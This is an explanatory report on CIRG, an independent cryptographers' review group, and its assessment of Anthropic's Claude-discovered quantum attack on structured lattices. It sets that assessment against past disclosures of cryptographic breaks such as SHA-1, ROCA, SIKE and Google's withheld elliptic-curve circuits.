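
*Top Cryptographers Form Emergency Group in Case AI Breaks the Internet* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Weis "brought the group to wide attention" by posting a link to its website. Most people thus first heard of CIRG from an engineer at the company whose unpublished work the group was reviewing, not from an announcement by the group.

Weis tried to correct this impression in a post on Sunday, which Otto quotes. He described CIRG as "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group" and added that nobody should take his earlier post as an announcement or as intentionally vague. Anthropic did not answer Otto's request for comment on the group or the rumors.

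By then the website had itself become a subject of rumor. Its "Statements" section had one entry, "Forthcoming statement", which led to a page that said the statement had not been published and gave no subject, date or affected product. Readers who had been hearing for days that a lab had broken encryption now saw that a group of leading cryptographers with "incident" in its name had something to announce. Tangermann opened his Futurism article with the forthcoming statement and linked it to fears that AI had secretly passed a major threshold. Science and Technology Daily reported that many people online thought the group was preparing the ground for AI companies to publish important breaks.

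They were partly right, since Anthropic's papers and CIRG's assessment came out the next day. But nothing on the empty page indicated that the result was mostly theoretical, which CIRG, like Anthropic, could have said in a sentence. Perhaps the members had promised to say nothing until Anthropic published, or had not yet agreed on their assessment. Either way, CIRG began by alarming many people who were not affected, even though it offers advice on how to communicate with people affected by a break.

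Paul Walsh, a critic of the AI companies, blames their employees. In *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, Walsh (2026) argues that security staff had to set aside other work to investigate vague claims and answer questions from journalists and customers. This is easy to believe, since even the German BSI had assigned its experts to the RSA claim. Walsh also thinks the employees deliberately caused this harm. He offers no direct evidence of this in Weis's case, and Weis had denied it two days earlier.

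Parodies of the website soon appeared. One, CIRGRGRGRGRGRG, presents itself as a review group for the review group of the review group, and so on for six levels, down to the real one. It has a "Forthcoming statement of the forthcoming statement". It also claims that AES-128 is broken by an attack needing 2²⁰⁰ steps of preparation, which is 2⁷² times the work of trying every key, and that RSA-2048 is broken by an attack that requires the private key. Its list of more than a hundred supposed members mixes real members of CIRG with Julius Caesar and the designers of AES, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. A note at the bottom calls the list "completely hallucinated".

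### Vaikuntanathan's reply

Vaikuntanathan gave the most direct response from inside the group. In a post on X that weekend, which Tangermann quotes, he called some of the "steady stream of speculation on social media about AI labs breaking cryptography" exaggerated and some of it wrong.

Later reporting supports Vaikuntanathan, who had dismissed only some of the speculation. Martin describes the social media claims that RSA had been broken as false. Mowshowitz also found that many of the rumors had no basis, but concluded that others had turned out to be "more than rumors".

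That also made them less useful at the time. A bank's security officer who read the post on Sunday could not tell whether the RSA claim was among the exaggerated rumors, the false ones or neither. Kalai was more specific on Monday. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reports her view that the work would not threaten today's encryption.

According to Science and Technology Daily, Vaikuntanathan also called for researchers to use the most powerful AI models to attack cryptographic algorithms, and for governments to fund this work. The attacks would test whether the algorithms are sound and help researchers find out, before an adversary does, whether AI can break them.

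### The meeting at MIT

Several reports link the group to a closed meeting at MIT in November. The most informative comes from MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026), Vaikuntanathan hosted the meeting, and researchers there discussed work that Anthropic had shared with them.

Curran, the commentator who noticed the change in the online agenda, dates the meeting to November 17. This fits CIRG's statement that Anthropic sent its results to "several of us" on November 16. If both dates are right, the meeting took place the day after some members received the results.

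It is less certain whether this was a meeting of CIRG. Science and Technology Daily reports only that the participants and the group's members were largely the same people. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026), a short summary of a report by The Information, calls it an invitation-only meeting of the new group. If so, CIRG existed almost two weeks before the public heard of it. But the summary relies on a single report, and CIRG has not said when or where it was founded. The members may equally have decided to form a group at the meeting or shortly afterwards, after seeing what an AI model could do.

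On November 29, CircleID wrote that nobody had established a connection between the speculation about AI and the group's formation. The reports show that the group's members had already been studying an AI company's results for two weeks, though this does not prove that they formed the group because of those results.

### Independence from Anthropic

No member lists an affiliation with Anthropic or OpenAI, and no public information contradicts Weis's statement that CIRG is independent. But his word alone is weak evidence because he works for one of the companies concerned. The group's website says members serve in a personal capacity, which separates them from their employers but does not rule out ties to AI companies. AI companies sometimes give academics grants, consulting work or free use of their models. CIRG has not disclosed whether any member has received such support.

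The only tie to Anthropic that CIRG has disclosed is early access to the papers. Reviewers cannot assess a secret result without seeing it, and researchers who find vulnerabilities often show them to a few trusted people before publication. But here Anthropic decided who would see the results and when everyone else could. If CIRG wants to see the next result early, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that holds it. CIRG has not said which members received the papers, whether they accepted any conditions, or whether Anthropic read the assessment before it appeared.

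Some members also have a stake in the systems under review, which could bias them in the opposite direction. A serious attack on structured lattices would damage standards that Lyubashevsky helped design and a field in which several others built their careers. They might therefore be tempted to play down such a result, whereas an AI company benefits when its model's discovery looks important. It is somewhat reassuring that the group urged NIST in its first statement to standardize public-key systems based on more diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency", which would make the world less dependent on structured lattices.

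Reviewers without such a stake would be hard to find, because the people best able to judge an attack on lattices are largely those who have spent years building or attacking lattice systems. They also tend to know one another. Nine of the 21 members work at four institutions, and MIT CSAIL's *Charles River Crypto Day @ MIT (STAR ROOM D463)* lists Kalai, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan among the organizers of the same seminar. Close colleagues can check each other's work quickly, but they may share assumptions that an outsider would question.

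Publishing the papers and code is a better safeguard than any statement about independence, because it lets outsiders repeat the analysis. But for findings that stay secret, the public would have to trust the reviewers' judgment, and the missing details about funding, conflicts of interest and conditions of access would matter much more.

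## How claimed breaks were checked and disclosed before

Before CIRG, no group was responsible for reviewing new attacks on widely used algorithms. The people who found an attack decided whom to tell, and it was checked by whoever had the time and knowledge. People who find flaws in cryptography have often tried to follow the more settled routine used in software security.

### The routine for software flaws

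A researcher who finds a bug in a web browser reports it privately to the company that makes the browser. The researcher then keeps quiet for a period called an embargo while the company confirms the bug and writes a fix. The researcher publishes when the fix is out or a deadline passes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, the company could leave the bug unfixed indefinitely.

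This routine, called coordinated disclosure, is a compromise in an old dispute outlined in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026). One side argued that publishing a flaw shows criminals how to exploit it. The other argued that publication lets people protect themselves and pushes vendors to act. Many researchers also hold back the technical details for a while after the fix appears. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the recommended wait as 30 days, which lets users install the patch before unskilled attackers can copy the method.

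This routine works poorly for a flaw in an algorithm's mathematics. Nobody owns RSA or AES. NIST can withdraw a standard, but it cannot update anyone's server, and a warning to every company that ships the algorithm would not stay private for long. A 90-day deadline is also too short if the replacement takes ten years. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports that embargoes on ordinary software usually last a few months, but that researchers often wait longer when the fix requires new hardware or a change to a technical standard.

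Just knowing that an attack exists can help attackers. A cryptanalyst who hears that a particular mathematical problem has an efficient solution knows what to work on and that the effort can succeed, whereas someone who hears about an unspecified browser bug still has millions of lines of code to search. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, gives the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

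### SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function that was once standard for digital signatures. A signer normally signs the short hash of a document, not the document itself. If two documents have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Such a pair is called a collision, and finding one for SHA-1 was supposed to take about 2⁸⁰ steps.

In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu reported a method for finding SHA-1 collisions in about 2⁶⁹ hash operations. They had circulated a three-page note among colleagues, and Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, told a large security conference about it. The full attack needed more computation than they could carry out, but the note included a working collision for a version of SHA-1 with 58 of its 80 steps. That persuaded other cryptographers to take the claim seriously months before the full paper appeared in August. There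 was no embargo, and no single vendor could have fixed SHA-1 during one.

NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, but others took longer. In February 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Anyone could check the match in seconds. Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting website certificates signed with SHA-1 only a few weeks earlier. The researchers withheld their code for 90 days, following Google's policy for software flaws.

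NIST retired SHA-1 in December 2022. GeekRadar reports that NIST's notice recommended replacing it with SHA-2 or SHA-3 and set the end of 2030 as the target for phasing it out. Companies that supply cryptographic modules to the US government needed part of that time to get new versions validated. The phaseout should end almost 26 years after the first attack. The public warning in 2005 gave careful organizations twelve years to switch before anyone demonstrated a collision, and many needed most of that time.

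### ROCA

ROCA was a 2017 flaw in Infineon's security chips. A team from CRoCS, a research center at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, and two partner institutions found it while examining large numbers of keys from smartcards. Because a single manufacturer had written the faulty code, the team could follow the usual process for disclosing software flaws quite closely.

According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the team told Infineon about the flaw in the first week of February and agreed to wait eight months before going public. The delay mattered because cracking a 2,048-bit key from an affected chip would have cost only $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time. CRoCS's *Public disclosure* (2017) adds that the researchers spent those months helping Infineon and other affected parties evaluate the flaw and limit the damage. Microsoft, Google and several computer makers had released updates by the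 time the team announced the flaw in October.

CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), from the team that protects the EU's institutions, also told users to test their keys with the researchers' tools or ask their vendors, and to replace any vulnerable keys and devices. Users with unaffected keys could find that out quickly and stop worrying.

The embargo also left owners of the affected chips using weak keys through most of 2017 without knowing it. Some of the chips were made as early as 2012, as Flaherty reports in *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2017) presumed that someone had been exploiting the flaw for years, and criticized Infineon for delaying public awareness. Estonia had issued about 750,000 national identity cards with the chips. The researchers told Estonian authorities about the problem at the end of August,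 and the authorities suspended the cards' certificates in November.

The October announcement left out the method, which the team was saving for a conference at the end of the month. Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange soon reproduced the attack from the limited information available. Another security researcher, Halvar Flake, took this as evidence against embargoes, and against partial disclosure in particular.

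### SIKE

At the end of July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted a paper describing an attack on SIKE, together with a program that carried it out. NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition less than four weeks earlier.

Skeptics could check the SIKE break without an expert's opinion by running the program themselves. Other researchers wrote their own versions within days, and SIKE's designers soon acknowledged that the scheme was insecure and told people not to use it. Its basic design dated from 2011. Keyfactor's *Mathematics* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells tools for managing cryptographic keys, says some cryptographers weren't completely surprised by the break, but most of those working on the standards hadn't expected it.

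Immediate publication did little harm because hardly anyone depended on SIKE. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on some real browser connections in 2019, but always in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve system, so recordings of that traffic remained protected. If every browser had already used SIKE alone, the same program would have let anyone with a PC read private traffic until browsers and servers switched to something else.

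### Chen's lattice claim

On April 10, 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for some versions of Learning with Errors, the problem that most of the new standards rely on. No existing quantum computer could run the algorithm, so people could check the claim only by reading the proof.

Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called the paper a serious effort by a serious researcher. A week after the paper appeared, none of the specialists he had asked was ready to give a verdict. The algorithm had nine stages and used tools that few of them had seen in this field. Aaronson opened his blog's comments to anyone studying the paper. Hans Heum, who worked between lattices and quantum algorithms, set up a chat server to bring researchers from both fields together, and 400 people joined in two days.

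Omri Shmueli published a paper pointing out an error, but Chen replied that it was not a real problem. On April 18, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found another error, in the ninth stage. Chen confirmed it the same day, eight days after posting his paper. In a note reproduced in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024), he thanked them both, said he did not know how to fix the error and withdrew the main claim.

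Meanwhile, people who used lattice systems wanted to know whether those systems were in danger. Someone signing as D P (2024) asked this on the day the paper came out, in a thread on NIST's public mailing list for post-quantum cryptography. Others began comparing the parameters of Kyber and Dilithium with the conditions in Chen's theorem. Divesh Aggarwal, now a member of CIRG, told them this was premature and that it was most important to check whether the result was correct.

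The cryptographer Nigel Smart nevertheless wrote an assessment that would have been useful if the result had held up. In *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, Smart (2024) concluded that the algorithm as stated did not apply to Kyber or Dilithium, though it did seem to apply to one family of systems for computing on encrypted data. He stressed that he was not an expert on quantum algorithms and that nobody had yet peer-reviewed Chen's paper. Over the next two days he updated the page after talking to Chen and to Vadim Lyubashevsky, another future member of CIRG, who pointed out that the algorithm assumed more data than an attacker normally gets from a real system.

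Two current CIRG members were already doing its kind of work, but only because it interested them. Wu and Vidick are better known for complexity theory and quantum computing than for lattice cryptography. A small private panel of lattice experts might have missed the error they found, or might have caught it before anyone outside the field had heard of the paper.

### Claims on NIST's forum in 2026

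Daniel Simon, who devised one of the earliest quantum algorithms, caused similar alarm on July 31, 2026. His draft described a quantum algorithm that, if correct, would have undermined confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Keyfactor reports that two weeks later Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that his argument could not work, and that a computer checked their proof. Simon posted a revised version on October 8, but the refutation still holds, according to PostQuantum's *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026). Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry know of no way around their theorem, though they have not claimed that none exists.

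A dispute about the signature scheme UOV has been harder to settle. UOV dates from 1999 and is a candidate in NIST's search for additional signature standards. On February 19, Furue and Ikematsu (2026) posted *Cryptanalysis on UOV and its Variants* to NIST's mailing list, reporting that their new attack reduced the estimated security of several versions of UOV and of a related candidate, SNOVA. Nobody had advance notice, and the candidates' designers replied in public. The SNOVA team wrote in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* that its preferred version was unaffected, and asked for more analysis before changing the others.

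On June 17 Furue announced on the pqc-forum mailing list that he and Ikematsu had withdrawn a complexity analysis, an estimate of how much work an attack takes. Their CRYPTO 2026 paper, *Key Recovery Attacks on UOV Using p^ℓ-truncated Polynomial Rings* (Furue and Ikematsu, 2026), still concludes that several versions of UOV fall short of their claimed security. In August Ding, Guo and Yang replied in *On Memory Effects in PWXL variants* (2026) that such estimates leave out much of the work of moving data in and out of memory. They consider three of the versions secure enough.

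Six months after the first post, experts were still arguing about how much computation the attack would take. No deployed system used UOV, but if one had, its users would not have known whether they faced an emergency until the argument ended.

### Google's withheld circuits

In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to carry out quantum attacks on elliptic curves with about a tenth of the resources. He had published such improvements before, but this time people objected that the details might help attackers more than defenders, because quantum computers might arrive before everyone had moved to safer systems. As a compromise, he and his colleagues decided to publish the resources the attack needed, keep the design of the quantum circuits secret, and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the circuits existed.

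Google consulted the US government and published a new estimate of what breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would require at the end of March 2026. Babbush and colleagues, including CIRG's Dan Boneh, estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. That is about a twentieth of earlier estimates. No such machine exists, so users did not have to act immediately, but the researchers urged cryptocurrency communities to start moving to post-quantum systems without delay.

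Aaronson, who had early notice, wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that the secrecy reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction needed and did not publish the answer. In the pqc-forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a reader signing as Simon (2026) asked whether anyone independent had reviewed the result, since he usually distrusted attacks whose details were missing. Another participant, Marin Ivezic, replied that the proof was arguably better than peer review for this kind of claim. Jeffrey Burdges called the proof "a cute way to generate buzz" and thought a well-funded attacker could simply hire people to rediscover the method.

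Google had written a program that tested a secret circuit on about 9,000 random inputs and counted its operations. The zero-knowledge proof showed that this program had run and accepted the circuit. Trail of Bits found bugs in the program and used them to produce a valid-looking proof for an impossibly efficient circuit that used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But relying on the original proof had meant trusting Google's code as well as the mathematics.

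The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, released circuits of his own on June 1. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes circuits that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's design but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the most demanding operations. Gidney congratulated him the same day. An earlier Google paper had contained the key ideas, and Gidney thought that announcing a secret solution had attracted more people to the problem. He concluded that researchers "should just publish openly".

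That conclusion is easier to accept for an attack that needs a machine nobody has. If Gidney had found an equally efficient attack that ran on ordinary computers, two months of secrecy could have helped anyone able to switch systems quickly, and open publication would have let thieves use the attack at once.

### What carries over to AI companies

How quickly outsiders could judge a claim depended heavily on what its authors gave them.

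| Claim | What outsiders could examine | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 collision, 2017 | Two files | Seconds |
| SIKE, 2022 | A working program | Hours to days |
| Chen, 2024 | A long proof | Eight days |
| Daniel Simon, 2026 | A draft proof | About two weeks |
| Google, 2026 | A zero-knowledge proof | Two months until someone published similar circuits |
| UOV, 2026 | An estimate of the attack's cost | Still disputed after six months |

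An AI company can often choose which kind of evidence to provide. It can release code that breaks a weakened version of a scheme, as Anthropic did for HAWK, or a computer-checked proof. A checked proof would have saved Chen's readers a week of searching for errors. It would not have settled the argument about UOV, because experts disagree about which computing resources to count. For results like that, people still have to judge what resources an attack would need in practice.

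Few people can check a claimed break. Keyfactor guesses that everyone qualified to review Daniel Simon's draft would fit in one room. It also reports that the main preprint archive for cryptography was on course to receive nearly 400 cryptanalysis papers in 2026, up from 325 in 2025. Chen's paper attracted hundreds of volunteers because such claims were rare. If AI models produce one every week, fewer people will set aside their own work to read each one.

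CIRG could help by giving companies one place to ask for reviewers and by writing plain accounts for users, as Smart did on his own initiative. Private review, such as the two weeks that Anthropic's results received in November, is a reasonable first step. But it excludes people like Wu and Vidick, whom nobody would have thought to invite, so it works best when the full paper follows soon.

Secrecy will probably not last longer for AI companies than it did for Google. Their competitors have similar models and can point them at the right problem once a rumor names it. Anthropic's model found the weakness in HAWK in only 60 hours of work, according to Keyfactor. A company that withholds a practical attack should therefore assume it has months at most, and agree on a publication date with the people preparing the fix.

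An AI company can disclose coding errors almost exactly as ROCA was disclosed, because each library has maintainers who can repair it. If the company found a break of RSA or ML-KEM, it would have to choose which browser makers, cloud providers, banks and governments to warn first. Even Estonia, which ran its national identity system on the faulty chips, heard about ROCA almost seven months after Infineon did.

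## The group's first assessment: Anthropic's lattice results

CIRG's first case began on November 16, when Anthropic sent several of its members drafts of new results on lattice cryptography. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the US government also received drafts that day. Anthropic published four papers at about 6 p.m. on Monday, November 30, and CIRG released its assessment the same evening.

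By then the facts that worried readers most needed were already public. Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, wrote on X that Monday that he had obtained a copy of the result. He called it "very significant", said that someone seemed to have found it entirely by prompting Claude, and added that it did not concern RSA. He withheld the details out of courtesy to the authors. Constantin reports that an anonymous US government source had told New Scientist the work was theoretical. Hours later, Anthropic and CIRG also said that the work was theoretical and did not concern RSA.

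### What the four papers contain

The most prominent paper, whose title begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices", proves that a quantum computer could solve certain problems about structured lattices much faster than previously known if the lattices are large enough. The attack covers integral lattices, and module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings.

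A module lattice is made up of k components of equal size n, where k is called the rank and n the degree. The pattern inside each component is called a "power-of-two cyclotomic ring". Each row of numbers repeats the row above, shifted by one place, and the number pushed off the end returns to the start with its sign reversed. The degree must be a power of two, such as 256.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on Module-LWE, the version of Learning with Errors for these lattices. Ring-LWE is the special case with a single component. Ryan adds a third NIST scheme, FN-DSA (formerly FALCON), which relies on a related problem called NTRU. CIRG writes that the attack works on "some versions of Ring- and Module-LWE", and Ryan notes that other settings, such as the size of the random errors, strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

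According to CIRG, the other three papers strengthen the theoretical foundation for a different group of systems, those that use unstructured lattices. CIRG does not describe the papers individually. Such a foundation is usually a proof that anyone who could break the system could also solve a lattice problem that researchers have studied for decades without success. A stronger proof gives people more reason to trust the system but does not change the system itself.

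Martin mentions ML-KEM and ML-DSA, then reports loosely that the three papers support the security of "such lattice-based encryption systems". Anthropic and CIRG say only that the papers support the security of unstructured lattices, which neither standard uses.

Unreleased Claude models found all these results. In the announcement, most of which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic says it is publishing "the most impactful full papers and proofs". This wording suggests that the company's drafts also contained some lesser results.

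### Is the attack classical or quantum?

The attack on ML-KEM needs a quantum computer, and CIRG points out that it would have to be far more powerful than one that could break older public-key systems, such as RSA and elliptic curves, with Shor's algorithm. CIRG adds that large quantum computations take far more resources than classical computations of similar scale, so even a direct comparison of the number of steps makes the new method look better than it is.

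Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Martin attributes this finding to the review group, but CIRG's text reads "Anthropic said it found no improvement". The group does not say that it repeated the search. A failed search is more reassuring if the company looked long and hard, which is one reason CIRG asks AI labs to report what they tried and how much effort they spent.

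A footnote in the assessment mentions a line of work that is unrelated to Anthropic's papers and received much less attention. Researchers have recently used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to design classical attacks on structured lattices. CIRG describes these attacks as "slightly subexponential", meaning that the work they require grows a little more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets larger. The footnote doesn't estimate how much computation they would take at practical sizes, so it is no reason for alarm, but it shows that the autumn's results in theoretical computer science had already been used against lattice cryptography.

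### Which lattices does it concern?

The attack works only on structured lattices because it exploits their repeating pattern. Ryan explains that this troubles specialists because the most practical attacks known until now essentially ignore the pattern and treat a structured lattice as a generic one. Cryptographers have therefore estimated the strength of structured systems on the assumption that the pattern gives an attacker no real help. Anthropic's paper shows that at extremely large sizes the pattern does help a quantum attacker, making a structured lattice weaker than a generic one of similar size.

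The assumption always rested on experience rather than proof, and it now has a clear exception. That is a reason to reexamine it, even though the exception is far from any real system and nobody has shown that the pattern helps at the sizes people use.

Anthropic also looked for better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices and reported finding none. CIRG took this, together with the three supporting papers, as "meaningful evidence" that mainstream systems of this kind would withstand quantum computers. The evidence is somewhat stronger than an ordinary failed search would provide, because Anthropic's models did find something when they worked on structured lattices.

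### How does its cost grow?

CIRG gives the running time of the attack, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank, such as k² or k³. CIRG does not specify which. If the rank stays fixed, the formula becomes n^O(log n), meaning the exponent is at most a constant multiple of log n. This is called quasi-polynomial growth.

Suppose n doubles. A polynomial algorithm that takes n³ steps then takes eight times as many, whatever n is. An exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps takes the square of its earlier number. Quasi-polynomial growth lies between the two. Each doubling of n multiplies the work by a larger factor than the last, but once n is large, that factor is tiny compared with the one for an exponential algorithm.

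Cryptographers count on exponential growth, or something close to it, because it lets users stay ahead of attackers with modest increases in size. CIRG therefore describes the result as being about scaling. Strengthening the standards in a certain way would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed.

The "certain way" is to make each component larger by raising n. By contrast, adding more components raises the rank, k, which appears in the exponent of the formula, so the computation needed for the attack grows steeply.

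### What does it cost at the sizes in use?

The designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA chose to add components. The number in each ML-KEM version's name is the component size multiplied by the number of components.

| Version | Size of each component (n) | Number of components (k) |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 256 | 3 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 256 | 4 |

ML-DSA also keeps n at 256 in all its versions. Anthropic's improvement thus concerns growth in n, which neither standard changes. Ryan says the degrees in all the standardized lattice schemes, including FN-DSA, are 256, 512 or 1,024, much smaller than the extremely large degrees the attack requires.

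The formula leaves out constants and other factors, so CIRG had to estimate separately how many quantum operations the attack would need at n = 256. It concluded that, even under assumptions that favor the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44.

Otto notes that this number has 302 digits. Martin says it would be much larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe even if each atom contained a universe of its own. NIST intends ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. An attacker would therefore do far better against ML-KEM with the older methods, which are already hopeless. Both standards remain unbroken, even by the cryptographers' broad definition of a break.

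CIRG offered 2¹⁰⁰⁰ only "to give a sense of scale". It has not given its actual estimate or listed its assumptions, so outsiders cannot repeat the estimate from the assessment alone. The group said it "used AI models to help optimize the current attack and estimate its cost", but did not name the models or explain how its members checked the models' work. If the models included Claude, the reviewers relied partly on a product of the company under review. However, the margin is so wide that CIRG's estimate could be wrong by an enormous factor without changing its conclusion.

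### What the group left open

CIRG called its document an initial assessment and qualified its main conclusions with the words "at present". It said it was "reasonable to expect that the attack will be improved in the near future". It saw a key question in whether such improvements would make it easier to break the NIST standards or other practical systems that use structured lattices, but it did not try to answer that question and gave no probability or date.

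CIRG predicts improvements to the attack, but it does not predict that ML-KEM will soon be broken. The improvements might, like the original result, matter only to theorists.

The assessment's cost estimate covers the two finished standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but not FN-DSA or the many structured-lattice systems that NIST has not standardized. Ryan does not consider FN-DSA broken either, but says that researchers should reassess the strength of all three NIST schemes given the new results. He expected this to take weeks or months. NIST had not yet commented when he wrote on December 1.

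In the assessment, CIRG calls the algorithm Anthropic's "most prominent claim" and analyzes what would follow from it, but does not say that its members verified the proof. Two weeks may have been enough for several lattice specialists to study the argument closely, but the group has not described how its members divided the work or how far they got.

### How Anthropic described the results

Anthropic and CIRG agreed that there was no immediate danger. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, and that at real key sizes its method was "dramatically slower" than existing ones. The two texts differ on other points in ways that could lead readers to different conclusions.

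CIRG and Anthropic differ on the future of the attack. Anthropic wrote that it had tested whether the method could be extended into a practical threat to widely deployed systems, and that "it could not". This can only mean that the company tried and failed in the time it spent on the question, although the wording sounds like a proof of impossibility. CIRG is more accurate in expecting improvements soon and leaving their effect open. Anthropic's sentence was nevertheless repeated more widely. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which cites the BBC, as saying that the method could not be extended into a practical threat.

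Anthropic also told the public that the attack is faster only for "very large key sizes". This is a reasonable simplification, but it doesn't distinguish between larger components and more components. The larger versions of ML-KEM have a higher rank, which puts them further from the range where the attack works well, but somebody who read only the announcement might conclude the opposite. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support.

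Anthropic was more outspoken than the reviewers about structured lattices in general. It said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" and called them "a limited signal" that someone could find weaknesses there in the future. In the same announcement, it described ML-KEM and ML-DSA as two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. The lattice standards can look less secure than they did a month earlier and still be among the best options, because a large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves outright.

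CIRG does not rank the standards or say how much its own confidence has changed. It comes closest when it calls for NIST to standardize more diverse designs. Perhaps 21 people could agree on that recommendation more easily than on a statement about confidence. The plainest public admission that structured lattices now look weaker in the long run came from Anthropic, which had found the attack. Anthropic also had something to gain from saying so, because a result that reduces confidence in a federal standard makes its models look more capable.

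### How cryptographers received them

Aaronson drew the harshest conclusion, a few hours before the papers came out. Working from the title and assuming the result was correct, he wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", because nobody could still consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for a quantum computer. He meant "hard" in the asymptotic sense. In the same post he said the attack would be impractical even with a large quantum computer, so he and CIRG did not disagree about the danger to users.

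He expected cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices. He recalled asking NIST's supporters in 2022 why they wanted to "dance on the ledge" when they could have accepted larger keys and a problem with less structure. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The usual answer is that larger keys slow down every connection. Otto notes that NIST has at least prepared for trouble with lattices in general by picking a backup standard, HQC, that uses different mathematics.

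After reading the papers, Aaronson added an update, which Tsai quotes. He now thought the most important new information was how steeply the computation required for the attack rises with the rank. He wrote that the effect on encryption using Ring-LWE or Module-LWE might depend strongly on whether anyone could improve that part of the attack. This considerably softened his first verdict. His statement that Module-LWE was no longer hard had been too broad, because the title he based it on mentioned only small ranks. He also referred readers to CIRG's assessment and to a commentary by CIRG member Chris Peikert.

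Ryan, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, was calmer. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the result breaks ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA, and said that lattice systems still had solid foundations. He saw the result as a new line of attack that researchers would need to explore, and as advance notice to organizations that standards bodies might change their recommendations later. He wrote that people who neither study nor deploy post-quantum cryptography did not need to worry.

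Some other reactions came from people with a commercial interest. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Says Anthropic Result Does Not Change Current Security Estimates* (2026) reports that the venture capital firm (a16z) left its estimates unchanged for ML-KEM, ML-DSA and its own proof system, Jolt, but saw longer-term questions about module lattices. This matches CIRG's view but isn't fully independent support, because CIRG member Justin Thaler works for the firm.

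Eli Ben-Sasson, who runs the blockchain company StarkWare, had the opposite incentive. He says openly that he has spent many years on hash functions and co-invented STARKs, a proof system that uses them. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) agrees that there is no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the result. He argues that lattices contain patterns, which AI is exceptionally good at spotting, and that cryptography based on hash functions is less patterned and so more resistant to AI.

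His argument fits the new result well, since Anthropic's attack exploits a pattern. But hash functions cannot do everything that lattices do. They work well for signatures, as in NIST's SPHINCS+, and for proof systems such as his own, but nobody knows how to build a practical key exchange from hash functions alone, and key exchange is where ML-KEM already protects most of the traffic. Ben-Sasson wants systems that can switch from one kind of mathematics to another, and he does not suggest abandoning lattices overnight.

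Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) collected reactions in Australia. Dimitrios Salampasis of Swinburne University of Technology thought the result mattered mainly as a sign that AI could generate new knowledge as well as make businesses more productive. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, criticized Anthropic for letting speculation build for weeks, which fed false reports that the company had broken the encryption people use today. Aaronson had made a similar complaint about the delay, but neither accused the company of exaggerating the result once it was released.

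### How the press covered them

Coverage improved sharply once reporters had documents to read. Martin's headline said the discovery was not a threat, and Otto's said it was a reason to pay attention, not to worry. Reuters, in a story by Raphael Satter that Tsai quotes, led with Anthropic's lower long-term confidence in the two standards and immediately added that the finding posed no practical threat. It also mentioned that future quantum computers would need extraordinary resources to use the attack, a point that would have calmed many readers over the weekend.

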